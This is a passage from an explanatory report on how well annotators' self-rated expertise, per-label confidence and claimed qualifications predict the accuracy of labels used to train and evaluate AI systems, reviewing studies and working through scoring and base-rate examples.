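The seven usable correlations for self-ratings average 0.20. At that level, if two students are picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is more accurate about 57% of the time. With 70 students, each correlation is uncertain by more than 0.2 in either direction, so the differences between lists mean little. The *Survivor* list has no usable correlation because all but one student chose the lowest rating. A developer would have the same problem if nearly every applicant claimed to be an expert.

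These were favorable conditions for self-ratings. One question asked students to rate their knowledge "of the order of American holidays", which nearly describes the task, and specific questions usually work better than global ones. The students also took part for course credit, so they had little reason to exaggerate. Their confidence ratings for each list predicted accuracy better on most lists, but they gave those ratings after finishing the list.

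The model-based estimate required no self-ratings and no answer key. It works like this:

1. The model assumes that every item has a position on a line, and that this position is the same for all students.
2. Each student has only a blurred idea of the positions. For each item, the model draws a value from a bell curve centered on the shared position. The width of the curve, σ, differs between students but is the same for all the items that one student ranks.
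3. The student's ranking is the order of the drawn values.
4. A computer then works backward from the real rankings. It searches for the positions and widths that would make those rankings probable. Students who stay close to the common order get a small σ, and students who stray from it get a large one.

If two items are one unit apart on the line, a student with a σ of 0.5 will swap them about 8% of the time, and a student with a σ of 2 will swap them about 36% of the time. A small σ therefore suggests good knowledge.

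Part of the model's advantage arises because σ and the accuracy score come from the same ranking. A lucky guess that moves a student closer to the truth will usually also move them closer to the group's order, which improves both numbers. The self-rating had to predict a ranking the student hadn't yet made. The model's correlations of 0.40 to 0.95 show that researchers can score a group fairly well without knowing the answers, but not that σ from one list would predict accuracy on another. The self-rating's coarse five-point scale doesn't explain the gap, since σ's correlations with accuracy barely changed when Lee and colleagues sorted it into five bins.

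The model also assumes that the group's shared idea of the order is roughly correct. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it will probably fail if most people hold the same false belief or if different cultures have different justifiable answers, both of which can happen with safety labels.

### Forecasters and scientists

One ranking of ten items is a noisy measure of what a student knows, and this noise may have hidden part of the relation between self-ratings and accuracy. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) uses much more data on each person. It analyzes 515 forecasters who worked alone in the Good Judgment Project, predicting political and economic events in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They made forecasts on an average of 113 questions each.

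The forecasters gave probabilities, which the researchers scored with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = 2 × (p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident wrong one scores 2, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The researchers averaged the scores over the days a question was open and adjusted for how hard the question was. Forecasters also rated their own expertise in the subject of a question, from 1 (not at all expert) to 5 (extremely expert).

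Atanasov and Himmelstein split each forecaster's questions at random into two halves. Accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on the other, so some people were consistently better forecasters. Self-rated expertise was even more stable, with a correlation of 0.97 between the halves. But the correlation between self-rated expertise and accuracy was 0.00 among the 404 forecasters who gave ratings.

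Noise can't explain this result. With 404 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.10, and correcting for imperfect reliability would only raise the upper end to about 0.12. The figure of 0.97 means that some people habitually claim more expertise than others, whatever the question is about. If annotators give a developer the same self-rating twice, they are therefore consistent in what they claim, but their ratings may still not predict their accuracy.

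The zero may not apply directly to labeling, because subject knowledge had little to do with accuracy in this tournament. Scores on political knowledge tests correlated with accuracy at only 0.10, and holding an advanced degree at 0.01, compared with 0.27 for scores on reasoning tests. So even perfect self-reports of knowledge would have been weak predictors of accuracy. Self-ratings might be more useful in a task where people who know the subject do much better than people who don't.

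Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, studied a task that most people would expect to be like that. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. The experts briefly described their training and experience to each other, then privately rated themselves and everyone else in the room, from 0 to 10, on how well each would do on test questions about the workshop's topic. The test had five to ten questions with numerical answers, which the researchers took from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. Participants answered alone, most discussed the questions, and then everyone answered again.

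Experts' ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with the average rating from their peers. They agreed closely even in workshops where most people had never met and had heard only about a minute of introduction from each person. But the experts and their peers were relying on the same information, so the peer ratings don't independently confirm the self-ratings. Peer ratings rose with years of experience, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84 across the workshops. Likewise, when a developer backs up candidates' self-ratings with references from colleagues, both may reflect the same CV.

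Peer ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. A positive correlation here means that higher-rated experts did better. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, and none of the twelve was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that only testing, not status, can identify the accurate experts.

Their data also leave open that self-ratings may weakly predict accuracy. The workshops had between 13 and 25 participants, so even a correlation of 0.39 was not statistically significant, and a handful of questions measures anyone's accuracy poorly. The average correlation across the workshops, weighted by their size, is about 0.18 both before and after discussion. That is compatible with no relation, but also with the 0.29 typical of self-ratings.

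Burgman and colleagues did not report how self-ratings correlated with accuracy. Self-ratings correlated with peer ratings at 0.85. If peer ratings correlate with accuracy at 0.18, the correlation between self-ratings and accuracy could mathematically be anything from about −0.37 to 0.67. A weak positive correlation is the most natural guess, because the two kinds of rating were so similar. Overclaiming probably would not explain a weak correlation, because most of the experts rated themselves slightly lower than their peers did.

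### When self-rated experts did better

The best-known result in favor of self-ratings comes from American football. In Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (2018), 100 people from Mechanical Turk predicted the winners of each week's games in the 2017–2018 season. They first rated their knowledge of the NFL on a five-point scale from "not knowledgeable at all" to "extremely knowledgeable". Those in the top category, an average of 18 people a week, came closest to the accuracy of 94 sports journalists and other media experts. Their majority vote was right in 172.5 of the 256 games, counting ties as half, the same score as the media experts' majority vote.

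The researchers were mainly interested in the "surprisingly popular" method, in which people give an answer and estimate the share of others who will agree. The method selects the answer that more people gave than the group expected. With the self-rated experts, it got 174 games right. Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum* later reduced this to 170 because of a coding error that did not affect the two majority votes, so the method did slightly worse than they did instead of slightly better. Predictions from all 100 participants were clearly worse, so restricting the crowd to people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did help.

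Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the main weakness of this finding was that they chose to focus on the top category after seeing each category's accuracy. The result therefore needed a replication in which the researchers fixed the rule in advance.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tried to test self-ratings in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* They registered their plan before collecting data and also gave participants a knowledge quiz. They couldn't test self-ratings in their football study because only 6 of the 227 students called themselves extremely knowledgeable. In a second study, 309 people on Mechanical Turk each predicted 25 races in the 2018 US midterm elections, drawn at random from a set of 110.

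| Group | People | Individual accuracy | Majority vote | Votes per race (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 309 | 60.8% | 79.1% | 70 |
| Self-rated "extremely knowledgeable" | 32 | 68.2% | 77.3% | 7 |
| Perfect score on the quiz | 116 | 67.0% | 79.6% | 26 |

Individually, the self-rated experts were more than seven percentage points better than the whole sample and slightly better than the people who did best on the quiz. This is good evidence that an extreme self-rating can be informative. But the quiz was a weak comparison, since more than a third of the participants answered all 14 questions correctly and it couldn't distinguish the best participants from good ones.

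Rutchick and colleagues emphasized that the self-rated experts' majority vote was less accurate than the whole sample's. But the two groups differed in size as well as skill. About 70 people voted on each race in the whole sample, compared with only about 7 self-rated experts, and individual errors are less likely to cancel out in a small group. If a developer buys one label per item, the relevant measure is individual accuracy, which was higher among the self-rated experts. With many labels per item, restricting the pool to self-rated experts may lose more accuracy from the smaller group than it gains from their skill.

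The seven-point advantage is also more compatible with the weak correlations than it appears. On 25 races, luck alone gives people's scores a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. A seven-point gap between the top tenth of self-raters and the average would fit a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Self-ratings would then be somewhat more predictive than in the student rankings, but many self-rated experts would still score lower than many people who claimed less expertise.

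Another apparently favorable result compares self-ratings only with other self-ratings, so it doesn't bear on accuracy. In *Are Self-Assessments Reliable Indicators of Topic Knowledge?*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues asked 40 students and researchers in biology and related fields how familiar they were with topics in genomics and how well they knew individual technical terms. The topic ratings correlated in the expected way with a measure of knowledge built from the term ratings, and the researchers took this as evidence that topic self-ratings are generally valid. But someone who exaggerates their familiarity with a topic will probably exaggerate their familiarity with its vocabulary too.

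### Studies of annotators

*It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing* (Gadiraju, 2017) reports research in which paid annotators on crowdsourcing platforms often misjudged their own competence and took on tasks that were too hard for them, even though they wanted to keep a good reputation and rejected work would damage it. If so, a developer can't rely on annotators to choose only the work they are good at.

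Gadiraju and his coauthors therefore proposed selecting annotators by both how well they perform on a test and how accurately they assess their own performance. This raised accuracy by over 15% in sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude) and by nearly 6% in an image-checking task, compared with the usual method of selecting by performance alone.

These gains may sound like a success for self-ratings, but the method rewards something different from a high self-rating. Suppose four candidates take a test with ten items and then estimate their scores:

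| Candidate | Own estimate | Actual score | Passes on self-rating | Passes on test score | Passes on both score and self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | 9 | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | No | No | No |

A developer who relies on self-ratings alone hires both Ana and Carla, without knowing that Ana's estimate was accurate and Carla's was not. The developer can measure that accuracy only by comparing each person's estimate with their test score. Even an accurate self-assessment doesn't make someone a skilled judge, since Dev estimated his score perfectly and is still a poor choice.

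It is less clear why self-knowledge helps once the test scores are known. One possible reason is that scores on a short test depend partly on luck. If Ben guessed well on several items, his low estimate suggests that his next ten answers will be worse. Another is that people who know what they don't know may take more care with hard items, or skip them. The extra question takes little extra time when a developer is already running a test. But the difference between 15% and 6% suggests that the benefit varies a lot by task, so it may not be as large for toxic or medical content.

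Asking annotators which part of a field they know may work better than asking how good they are. In *Tell Me What You Read*, Yoshikawa, Iwakura and colleagues (2021) tried this with 49 chemistry graduate students, who marked chemical names in 504 English and 520 Japanese scientific abstracts. The students named their subfields, such as organic chemistry or drug discovery, and submitted the titles and abstracts of five papers relevant to their own research.

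A program then scored every pairing of a student with an abstract. A pairing got one point if the student had declared the abstract's subfield, plus up to one more point for how closely the abstract resembled the student's five papers. The program looked for the assignment with the highest total score, while giving all the students nearly equal amounts of work. In the version that compared an abstract with the most similar of the five papers, a student who had declared the right subfield and had a similarity of 0.4 would score 1.4. The program would favor that student over one from another subfield with a similarity of 0.7, who would score 0.7.

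The labels were more accurate when the assignment used both declared subfields and submitted papers. This supports asking annotators about specific topics before they start work. It is weaker support for self-rated expertise, because a chemistry student's subfield is mostly a fact about what they study, and the list of papers is evidence beyond a claim. Yoshikawa and colleagues' Japanese reference labels were also shaky. The two experts who first labeled each abstract agreed poorly, with an F1 score of 0.449 (1 is perfect overlap), before a third expert reconciled their labels.

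A more recent experiment used no self-reports but shows when a general rating of skill could help with assigning work, even if the rating were perfect. In Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba (2026), *Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling*, four people and a large language model guessed which of four emoji had followed a Twitter post. The people were right between 33% and 48% of the time, and the language model 44%. The researchers compared several ways of dividing up the posts when each of the five had to take an equal share:

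- Random assignment gave an accuracy of 39%.
- Assignment by each annotator's overall accuracy in the past also gave 39%.
- Assignment by an estimate of who was good at which posts gave 42%.

The second result makes sense. If everyone has to label the same number of items, it helps to know who is good at what, but not who is best overall, because the weaker annotators still do their full share. A question such as "How good are you at spotting harmful content?" can therefore improve accuracy only if the developer is free to turn candidates away or give some of them more work. When Moriyama and colleagues tried two methods that ignored workload limits, accuracy rose to 47% or 48%, mainly because nearly all the posts went to the best of the four people.

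### How far the results carry over to labeling

The student rankings and the scientists' workshops resemble labeling for factual accuracy, such as judging whether a dose is dangerous. For such labeling, a correlation of about 0.2 between self-ratings and accuracy is a reasonable starting guess, and the 0.00 from the forecasting tournament is probably too low. Forecasters predicted events that nobody could know in advance, and they had weeks to look things up. An annotator with a minute to judge a medical answer depends much more on what they already know.

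The results are a poorer guide to labels that apply a written policy, because the annotator has to understand the policy as well as the subject, and a question about subject knowledge doesn't measure understanding of the policy. Someone who knows a lot about extremist slang might rate themselves a 5 and still misapply a rule that exempts news reporting. None of these studies used the judgment of an affected group as the standard, so they don't show whether people can report how well they would match it.

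Many labeling items are easy, which also creates a statistical problem that the ranking tasks mostly avoided. Suppose only one item in ten is difficult, and annotators' accuracy on those items has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard deviation of their overall accuracy is then only 1 point. If average accuracy is 95% and the developer scores each annotator on 100 gold items, chance adds about 2.2 points of noise. A true correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and accuracy would then appear as about 0.12. Testing annotators only on difficult items would give a fairer answer.

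Incentives probably make the biggest difference. The best evidence for self-ratings comes from the football and election predictors, where people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were more accurate. But everyone was paid a dollar regardless of their self-rating, so they had no reason to choose the top category unless they believed it. If a developer offers work only to people who choose that category, people who would otherwise have said "moderately knowledgeable" will choose it too.

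## Is confidence in a single answer more informative than a general claim of expertise?

Annotators' general ratings of their own expertise are hard to compare because people use the same scale differently. A developer can partly avoid this problem by asking annotators how confident they are in each label as they give it. The developer can then compare confidence ratings from the same person, so it matters less whether that person tends to sound bold or cautious.

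### Two annotators and ten comments

Suppose Mia and Omar both label the same ten comments as toxic or harmless, and say how likely each label is to be right.

| Comment | Mia's confidence | Mia's label | Omar's confidence | Omar's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | Right | 95% | Right |
| 2 | 75% | Right | 95% | Right |
| 3 | 75% | Right | 95% | Right |
| 4 | 75% | Right | 85% | Wrong |
| 5 | 75% | Right | 85% | Wrong |
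| 6 | 55% | Right | 95% | Right |
| 7 | 55% | Right | 85% | Right |
| 8 | 55% | Right | 85% | Right |
| 9 | 55% | Wrong | 85% | Wrong |
| 10 | 55% | Wrong | 95% | Wrong |

Mia was right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 65%, while Omar was right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 90%. A developer who hired the more confident of the two would get the less accurate annotator. But each person's confidence helps predict which of their own labels are right. Mia got all five of her surer labels right and three of the other five, while Omar got four of his surer labels right and two of the others.

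In this example, confidence has good within-person validity, meaning that a person's surer labels are more accurate than the rest of their labels. It has poor between-person validity, because comparing people's confidence is a misleading way to judge who is more accurate.

The distinction matters when a developer combines labels. Mia and Omar disagree on comments 4 and 5. If the developer goes with whoever reports the higher percentage, they use Omar's label both times and the combined labels are 60% accurate. If the developer first converts each rating to "high for this person" or "low for this person", they use Mia's label both times and the accuracy is 80%.

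### Scoring confidence

The Brier score, which the forecasting tournament used for predictions, also works for confidence in labels. Without the tournament's doubling, it is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Mia scores 0.15 and Omar scores 0.31, so a developer who took Omar's percentages literally would do worse than one who assumed each of his labels had a 50% chance of being right.

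An annotator gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by reporting her true confidence. If she believes a label has a 70% chance of being right and reports a probability of q, her expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest when q is 0.7. A developer can therefore pay bonuses for low Brier scores without giving annotators a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

Calibration error measures only how well the percentages match reality:

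1. Group the labels by stated confidence.
2. In each group, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign.
3. Average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of labels.

Mia's gaps are 25 points (she said 75% and was always right) and 5 points, so her calibration error is 0.15. Omar's gaps are 15 and 45 points, so his calibration error is 0.30. With only five labels in a group, luck could easily produce gaps this big, so a real test needs far more labels.

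A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful confidence ratings. Someone who is right 60% of the time and says "60%" for every label has a calibration error of 0, but never indicates which labels to recheck. Discrimination, the chance that a right label got a higher rating than a wrong one, captures this. It equals the area under a curve, which is why researchers usually call it AUC. To draw the curve for Omar, start with a strict cutoff and relax it:

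- At a cutoff of 95%, the developer accepts four of his six right labels (67%) and one of his four wrong ones (25%).
- At a cutoff of 85%, the developer accepts everything, so both shares are 100%.

Plotting the share of right labels against the share of wrong labels, with straight lines joining the points from zero, gives an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.71 for Omar and 0.81 for Mia. If the developer pools all 20 labels, the AUC is exactly 0.50, no better than chance. Omar's wrong labels came with higher confidence than any of Mia's right ones, which cancels out the information in each person's confidence ratings. A low AUC for a pool of annotators therefore doesn't show that individual annotators can't tell when they are wrong.

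### Confidence in radiology labels

Cocos, Masino and colleagues, in *Effectively Crowdsourcing Radiology Report Annotations*, tested annotators' confidence on medical text that most of them had no training to read. They recruited 56 people on Mechanical Turk without screening them for medical knowledge. The annotators read sentences from radiology reports about the ear, such as "The mastoid air cells are well-pneumatized", and decided whether each described a normal or an abnormal finding. They marked each label "very confident", "somewhat confident" or "not confident". The researchers mixed in gold sentences on which two experts had agreed.

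| Confidence | Share of ratings | Accuracy on gold sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 68% | 97.5% |
| Somewhat confident | 27% | 86.4% |
| Not confident | 5% | 53.4% |

About half the gold sentences were abnormal, so annotators who said they weren't confident did hardly better than guessing. Overall accuracy on the gold sentences was 94.1%. These accuracies imply that about a fifth of the labels came with one of the two lower ratings, and that these included about two-thirds of the mistakes. The AUC works out at about 0.75. It pools all the annotators, so it mixes within-person and between-person information, but it describes what a developer could gain by rechecking the less confident labels.

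When the majority label was "normal", annotators agreed more on the sentences they felt more confident about (r = 0.46), but confidence and agreement were unrelated when it was "abnormal" (r = −0.06). This weakness in the confidence ratings would matter for safety labeling, where the counterpart of an abnormal finding is a harmful answer, which is what developers least want to miss.

Cocos and colleagues didn't weight votes by confidence. They weighted them by each annotator's accuracy on gold sentences, and used confidence only to filter the labels before training a classifier:

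- With all 717 sentences, the classifier was 90% accurate.
- Without the "not confident" labels, 690 sentences remained and accuracy was 91%.
- With only the "very confident" labels, 532 sentences remained and accuracy was 88%.

The one-point gain is about three of the 323 test sentences, so it could be luck. The 88% is partly due to less data. When the researchers cut the two larger sets to 532 sentences as well, accuracy from training on them fell to 86% and 85%. Confident labels seem to have been slightly better training material per sentence, but discarding a quarter of the data lowered accuracy more than the better labels raised it.

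### Weighting votes by confidence

A developer with several labels per item can keep all of them and give the confident ones more weight. *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) provides the confidence ratings needed for this in a dataset of 7,516 replies to rumors on X, in nine languages. Annotators decided whether each reply confirmed, rejected, questioned or only commented on the original post, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If they chose 3 or less, they also had to give a second-choice label or say they were too uncertain to pick one.

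The simplest of their confidence-based rules converts each rating to a weight between 0 and 1 and picks the label with the highest total weight. Two hesitant annotators with weights of 0.3 would lose to one confident annotator with a weight of 0.9, though they would win an ordinary vote. Another rule also counts second choices. One person's 4 may be another's 2, so a more elaborate rule, the Bayesian soft vote, adjusts each annotator's ratings according to how often that annotator agrees with the others. This would help with a pair like Mia and Omar if there were enough other annotators, but it also reduces the influence of an expert whom the others repeatedly outvote.

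Oyama, Baba and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers’ Self-reported Confidence Scores*, let a statistical model work out how much each person's confidence is worth. They extended a well-known model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates annotators' error rates without reference labels. For yes-or-no labels, the extended model works as follows:

1. It takes the share of annotators who said "yes" to an item as a first estimate of how likely "yes" is to be true.
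2. Using these estimates, it calculates how often each annotator says "yes" when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no". It also calculates how often each annotator reports high confidence in right labels and in wrong ones.
3. It uses these rates to revise the probability that each item's true label is "yes".
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose an annotator says "toxic" for 80% of toxic comments and 20% of harmless ones. A "toxic" label from her then multiplies the odds that the comment is toxic by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Suppose also that she reports high confidence in 70% of her correct "toxic" labels and 30% of her mistaken ones. High confidence multiplies the odds by a further 0.7/0.3, for a total of about 9.3, while low confidence multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, for a total of about 1.7. If she were equally confident whether right or wrong, the extra factor would be 1, so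 overconfidence alone would not give her labels more weight in the model.

For each of ten bird photographs, Oyama and colleagues asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to choose between two species names and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers split each person's ratings into high and low at that person's median, which removes most differences in how people use the scale. They then divided the annotators into groups and compared the accuracy of different ways of combining their labels.

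A plain majority vote was as accurate as the models when each photograph had 50 annotators. The models that used confidence were more accurate than both the majority vote and the original Dawid–Skene model when there were only five or ten. The largest gain came from the version that estimates separately how each person uses confidence, with five annotators per photograph.

A second experiment used 120 general-knowledge questions and 42 annotators from a Japanese platform. With ten answers per question, the majority vote again did as well as the confidence models. With an average of five, the confidence models were better, but this time the version that treats everyone's confidence alike did best. The researchers thought this was because people's average confidence varied less here than in the bird experiment. When people use the scale similarly, the extra parameters for each person may add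 more noise than information. Confidence helped most when there were few labels per item, as is usual when labels are expensive.

Average confidence also gave some indication of which annotators were more accurate. In the bird experiment, it correlated with accuracy at 0.455, compared with the typical 0.29 for general self-ratings. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.28 to 0.60, so the true difference could be small. But the annotators gave these ratings after seeing the photographs, and the underlying correlation is probably higher because ten items are a poor measure of accuracy.

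Confidence weighting can also help when a language model does the labeling. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from a small OpenAI model on eight classification tasks. Weighting the answers by the model's stated confidence beat a plain majority vote, and a 0-to-10 scale worked better than three verbal levels. According to the paper, this suggests that the ratings rank answers usefully, not that they are well calibrated. The paper recommends that developers check the method on their own task first.

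### When confidence strengthens the wrong answer

People tend to feel sure of common misconceptions. When most annotators share one, weighting their votes by confidence won't help the few who know better outvote them.

Grüning and Krueger (2022), in *Vox Peritorum*, published figures showing this problem. They reanalyzed 6,270 judgments by 97 people on US state capitals, general knowledge and photographs of skin lesions. Every question had two possible answers, and people rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

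| | Average confidence in right answers | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions most people got right | 79% | 68% |
| Questions most people got wrong | 71% | 73% |

Confidence separated right from wrong answers well on questions where the majority vote was already right. On questions where it wasn't, people with the wrong answer were slightly more confident than people with the right one. Right answers made up 35.1% of the votes on those questions, and weighting votes by average confidence would lower that share to about 34.5%.

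Grüning and Krueger expect confidence to be a good sign of expertise in what psychologists call "kind" environments, where people get quick and accurate feedback, but expect it not to indicate accuracy in "wicked" ones, where feedback is late, noisy or missing. Routine safety labeling is closer to wicked because annotators get little feedback. Developers could make it kinder by showing annotators the correct answers to gold items after they respond, but they would need a steady supply of new gold items.

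Saab, Elhajj and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Cognitive Bias in Crowdsourcing Systems*, went further and argued that plain voting usually beats confidence weighting. Their mathematical model represents the Dunning-Kruger effect as a curve:

confidence = ax² + bx + 1,

where x is a person's chance of answering correctly. They restrict a and b so that confidence starts at its maximum for people with no chance of being right, falls as x rises and then may recover. One of their examples uses a = 2 and b = −2.5. Confidence is then 1 for someone who is certain to be wrong, about 0.22 for someone with a 62.5% chance of being right, and 0.5 for someone who is certain to be right. Confidence weighting gives the person who is always wrong twice as many votes as the perfect expert. Saab and colleagues proved that under any such curve, plain voting does better on tasks in the harder half of their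 difficulty scale.

The proof depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and other evidence contradicts that shape. In every curve the model allows, an expert is at most as confident as someone with no competence. But Oyama and colleagues found that more confident annotators were usually more accurate, and McIntosh and colleagues found that poor performers were less confident than good ones.

Saab and colleagues' data are harder to dismiss. The researchers used more than 200,000 answers from an app for playing along with the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* Players marked each answer as "no idea", "guessing" or "certain". Plain voting picked the right answer significantly more often than confidence weighting, though weighting did better on the easier questions. Counting only the "certain" answers did worst. When the researchers used their curve in reverse, treating very high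 confidence as a sign of low competence, the result beat plain voting.

These results are consistent with Oyama and colleagues' if the benefit of confidence weighting depends on the number of answers per question. The quiz questions had about 100 answers each, so random mistakes had mostly cancelled out, leaving little for confidence weighting to correct. The remaining errors would have come mainly from questions where many players shared a false belief, and confidence weighting makes those errors worse. Harder quiz questions also tend to have tempting wrong answers.

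How well confidence weighting works also depends on the crowd's knowledge. Saab and colleagues cite an experiment by Drazen Prelec and others in which people judged the prices of 90 artworks. Confidence weighting beat the majority vote when the judges worked in galleries or museums, but did worse than the majority vote when the judges were students who had never taken an art course. So a developer may need some evidence of annotators' knowledge before trusting their confidence.

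Confidence can also distort labels when nobody records it. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reposted a *Guardian* investigation into the annotators who assess Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic. One annotator said that when two people disagreed on a rating, they had to meet to resolve it, and the more domineering one bullied the other into changing their answer. This has the same effect as weighting by raw confidence, except that no one can correct for it afterward.

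### Hard items and ambiguous items

A single confidence rating doesn't show whether an annotator is unsure because she doesn't know enough or because the instructions allow more than one label. If she doesn't know whether two drugs interact, the developer should ask a pharmacist. If she knows what a comment means but can't tell whether the policy forbids it, more expertise won't help, and the developer should clarify the policy.

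Some confidence scales combine annotators' certainty about their own label with whether they expect others to agree. In *SCRum-9*, a confidence of 3 meant that annotators were "pretty sure" of their label but thought others might well choose a different one. Someone can be certain of their own reading and still expect disagreement, so it isn't clear what a developer can infer about accuracy from a 3.

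*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) concludes that annotators who label a post differently have often seen the same evidence but drawn the line in different places. It examines HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that led them to their label. For pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, the paper divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that either had. This overlap was more than half in 58.2% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Identical highlighting doesn't rule out misunderstanding, since both people may have noticed a slur while only one saw that the writer was quoting it. But if they do have different thresholds, both can reasonably be very confident, and picking the more confident annotator only selects one threshold over the other.

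Developers can separate the two kinds of doubt by asking annotators how likely their label is to be right under the policy and what share of other annotators would give the same label. Among people in Grüning and Krueger's data who gave the less popular answer, those who were right were slightly more confident than those who were wrong (71% versus 68%) and expected slightly less agreement from others (52% versus 55%). An annotator who is confident but expects little agreement may therefore know something others don't, but differences this small would identify few experts by themselves.

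### Skipping as a confidence report

Annotators can report low confidence by skipping an item, which makes their remaining labels more accurate but leaves some items unlabeled. If Mia skipped the five comments she was less sure about, her other labels would all be right, and someone else would have to label those five.

In December 2024 Google restricted when annotators assessing answers from its chatbot, Gemini, could skip a task. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on a TechCrunch report, the guidelines had previously told annotators to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or math. The new version read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Annotators were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the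 subject. They could still skip an item if it was missing essential information, such as the whole prompt or answer, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gave the example of a specialist cardiology question, which an annotator without a scientific background could previously have skipped. One annotator objected in internal correspondence that skipping was meant to pass such items to someone better qualified.

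Google replied that annotators also give feedback on style and format, which doesn't require expertise in the subject. A spokesperson said the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because annotators were only supposed to rate the parts they understood. The company also said the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, but taken together help it measure how well its systems work.

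This defense is reasonable if Google separates style ratings from factual accuracy ratings and leaves out the factual ratings that come with a note. The note then gives Google the same information as a skip, and Google also gets a useful style rating. If the factual ratings go into an average regardless of the notes, the change replaces missing labels with guesses. Google didn't say in its reply how it uses the notes.

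Later testimony suggests that annotators weren't always limited to the parts they understood. In the *Guardian* investigation of September 2025 that Casilli reposted, one of GlobalLogic's more specialized annotators said he got several questions a day he wasn't qualified to handle. He recently had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and math, subjects of which he had "no knowledge". Another annotator, a professional writer, had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

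Annotators who can skip without limit can avoid slow or unpleasant work, and overconfident annotators won't skip when they should. Payment rules can address the first problem. In *A Pricing mechanism for task quality-control in crowdsourcing*, Oka, Okimoto and colleagues proposed letting annotators choose between several reward plans, so that their choice reveals their confidence. For example, a developer could offer either 10 cents for a right label and nothing for a wrong one, or 8 cents regardless. An annotator who wants to maximize her average pay would take the first plan only if she is more than 80% sure of her label.

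The computer scientists Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou proposed a rule designed specifically for skipping. Annotators start with a small bonus, and the developer adjusts it using gold items that they can't tell apart from the rest. If the developer wants them to answer only when they are at least 80% sure, the rule is:

- a right label multiplies the bonus by 1/0.8 = 1.25;
- a skipped item leaves it unchanged;
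- a wrong label reduces it to zero.

If an annotator's confidence is c, answering multiplies her expected bonus by 1.25c and skipping leaves it unchanged, so answering is better only when c is above 0.8. With a starting bonus of $1 and three gold items, she would get $1.95 for three right labels, $1.56 for two right labels and a skip, and nothing if she got any wrong. Shah and Zhou called the version with a 50% threshold "double or nothing", because each right answer doubles the bonus. That threshold is too low when there are only two options, since people always think their preferred option is at least 50% likely.

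The rule gives annotators a reason to act on their real beliefs, but it can't make those beliefs accurate. With a threshold of 80%, Mia would skip all ten comments because she is never more than 75% sure. Omar would label all ten and get four wrong. A single threshold for everyone compares different people's confidence directly, so it brings back the problem item confidence was supposed to avoid. Omar might become more careful after losing his bonus a few times, but Mia would need to see how often she was right before she had a reason to label more.

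## Can a claimed qualification or background be believed?

People who overrate their own skill are usually sincere, but someone who invents a nursing license to get paid work is lying, and showing them their accuracy scores won't stop them. False claims of fact are easier to deal with in one way, because a developer can check a license but not a self-rating.

A wrong answer about a qualification can also be an honest misunderstanding. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021), in *Do you really code?*, point out that people who use Excel, manage a website's content or write HTML may say they have programming skill, although researchers looking for programmers wouldn't count them. A more exact question, such as "Have you written a program in Java or Python this year?", would prevent some of these mistakes, but dishonest candidates could also work out from it what to claim.

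### False claims about rare traits

When a developer wants annotators with a rare qualification or background, even a small rate of false claims can mean that most people who claim it don't have it. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 people, 1% of whom are nurses. All 100 nurses say they are nurses, and so do 2% of the other 9,900 people, which adds 198 false claims. About 98% of the pool answered honestly, but only about 34% of the 298 self-described nurses are nurses.

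In general, the share of claimants who really have a trait is

p / (p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the trait's share of the pool and f is the share of people without the trait who claim it. False claimants outnumber genuine ones as soon as f is larger than p / (1 − p), which for rare traits is almost the same as p.

| Share of the pool with the trait | Genuine claimants if 2% of the others lie | Genuine claimants if 10% of the others lie |
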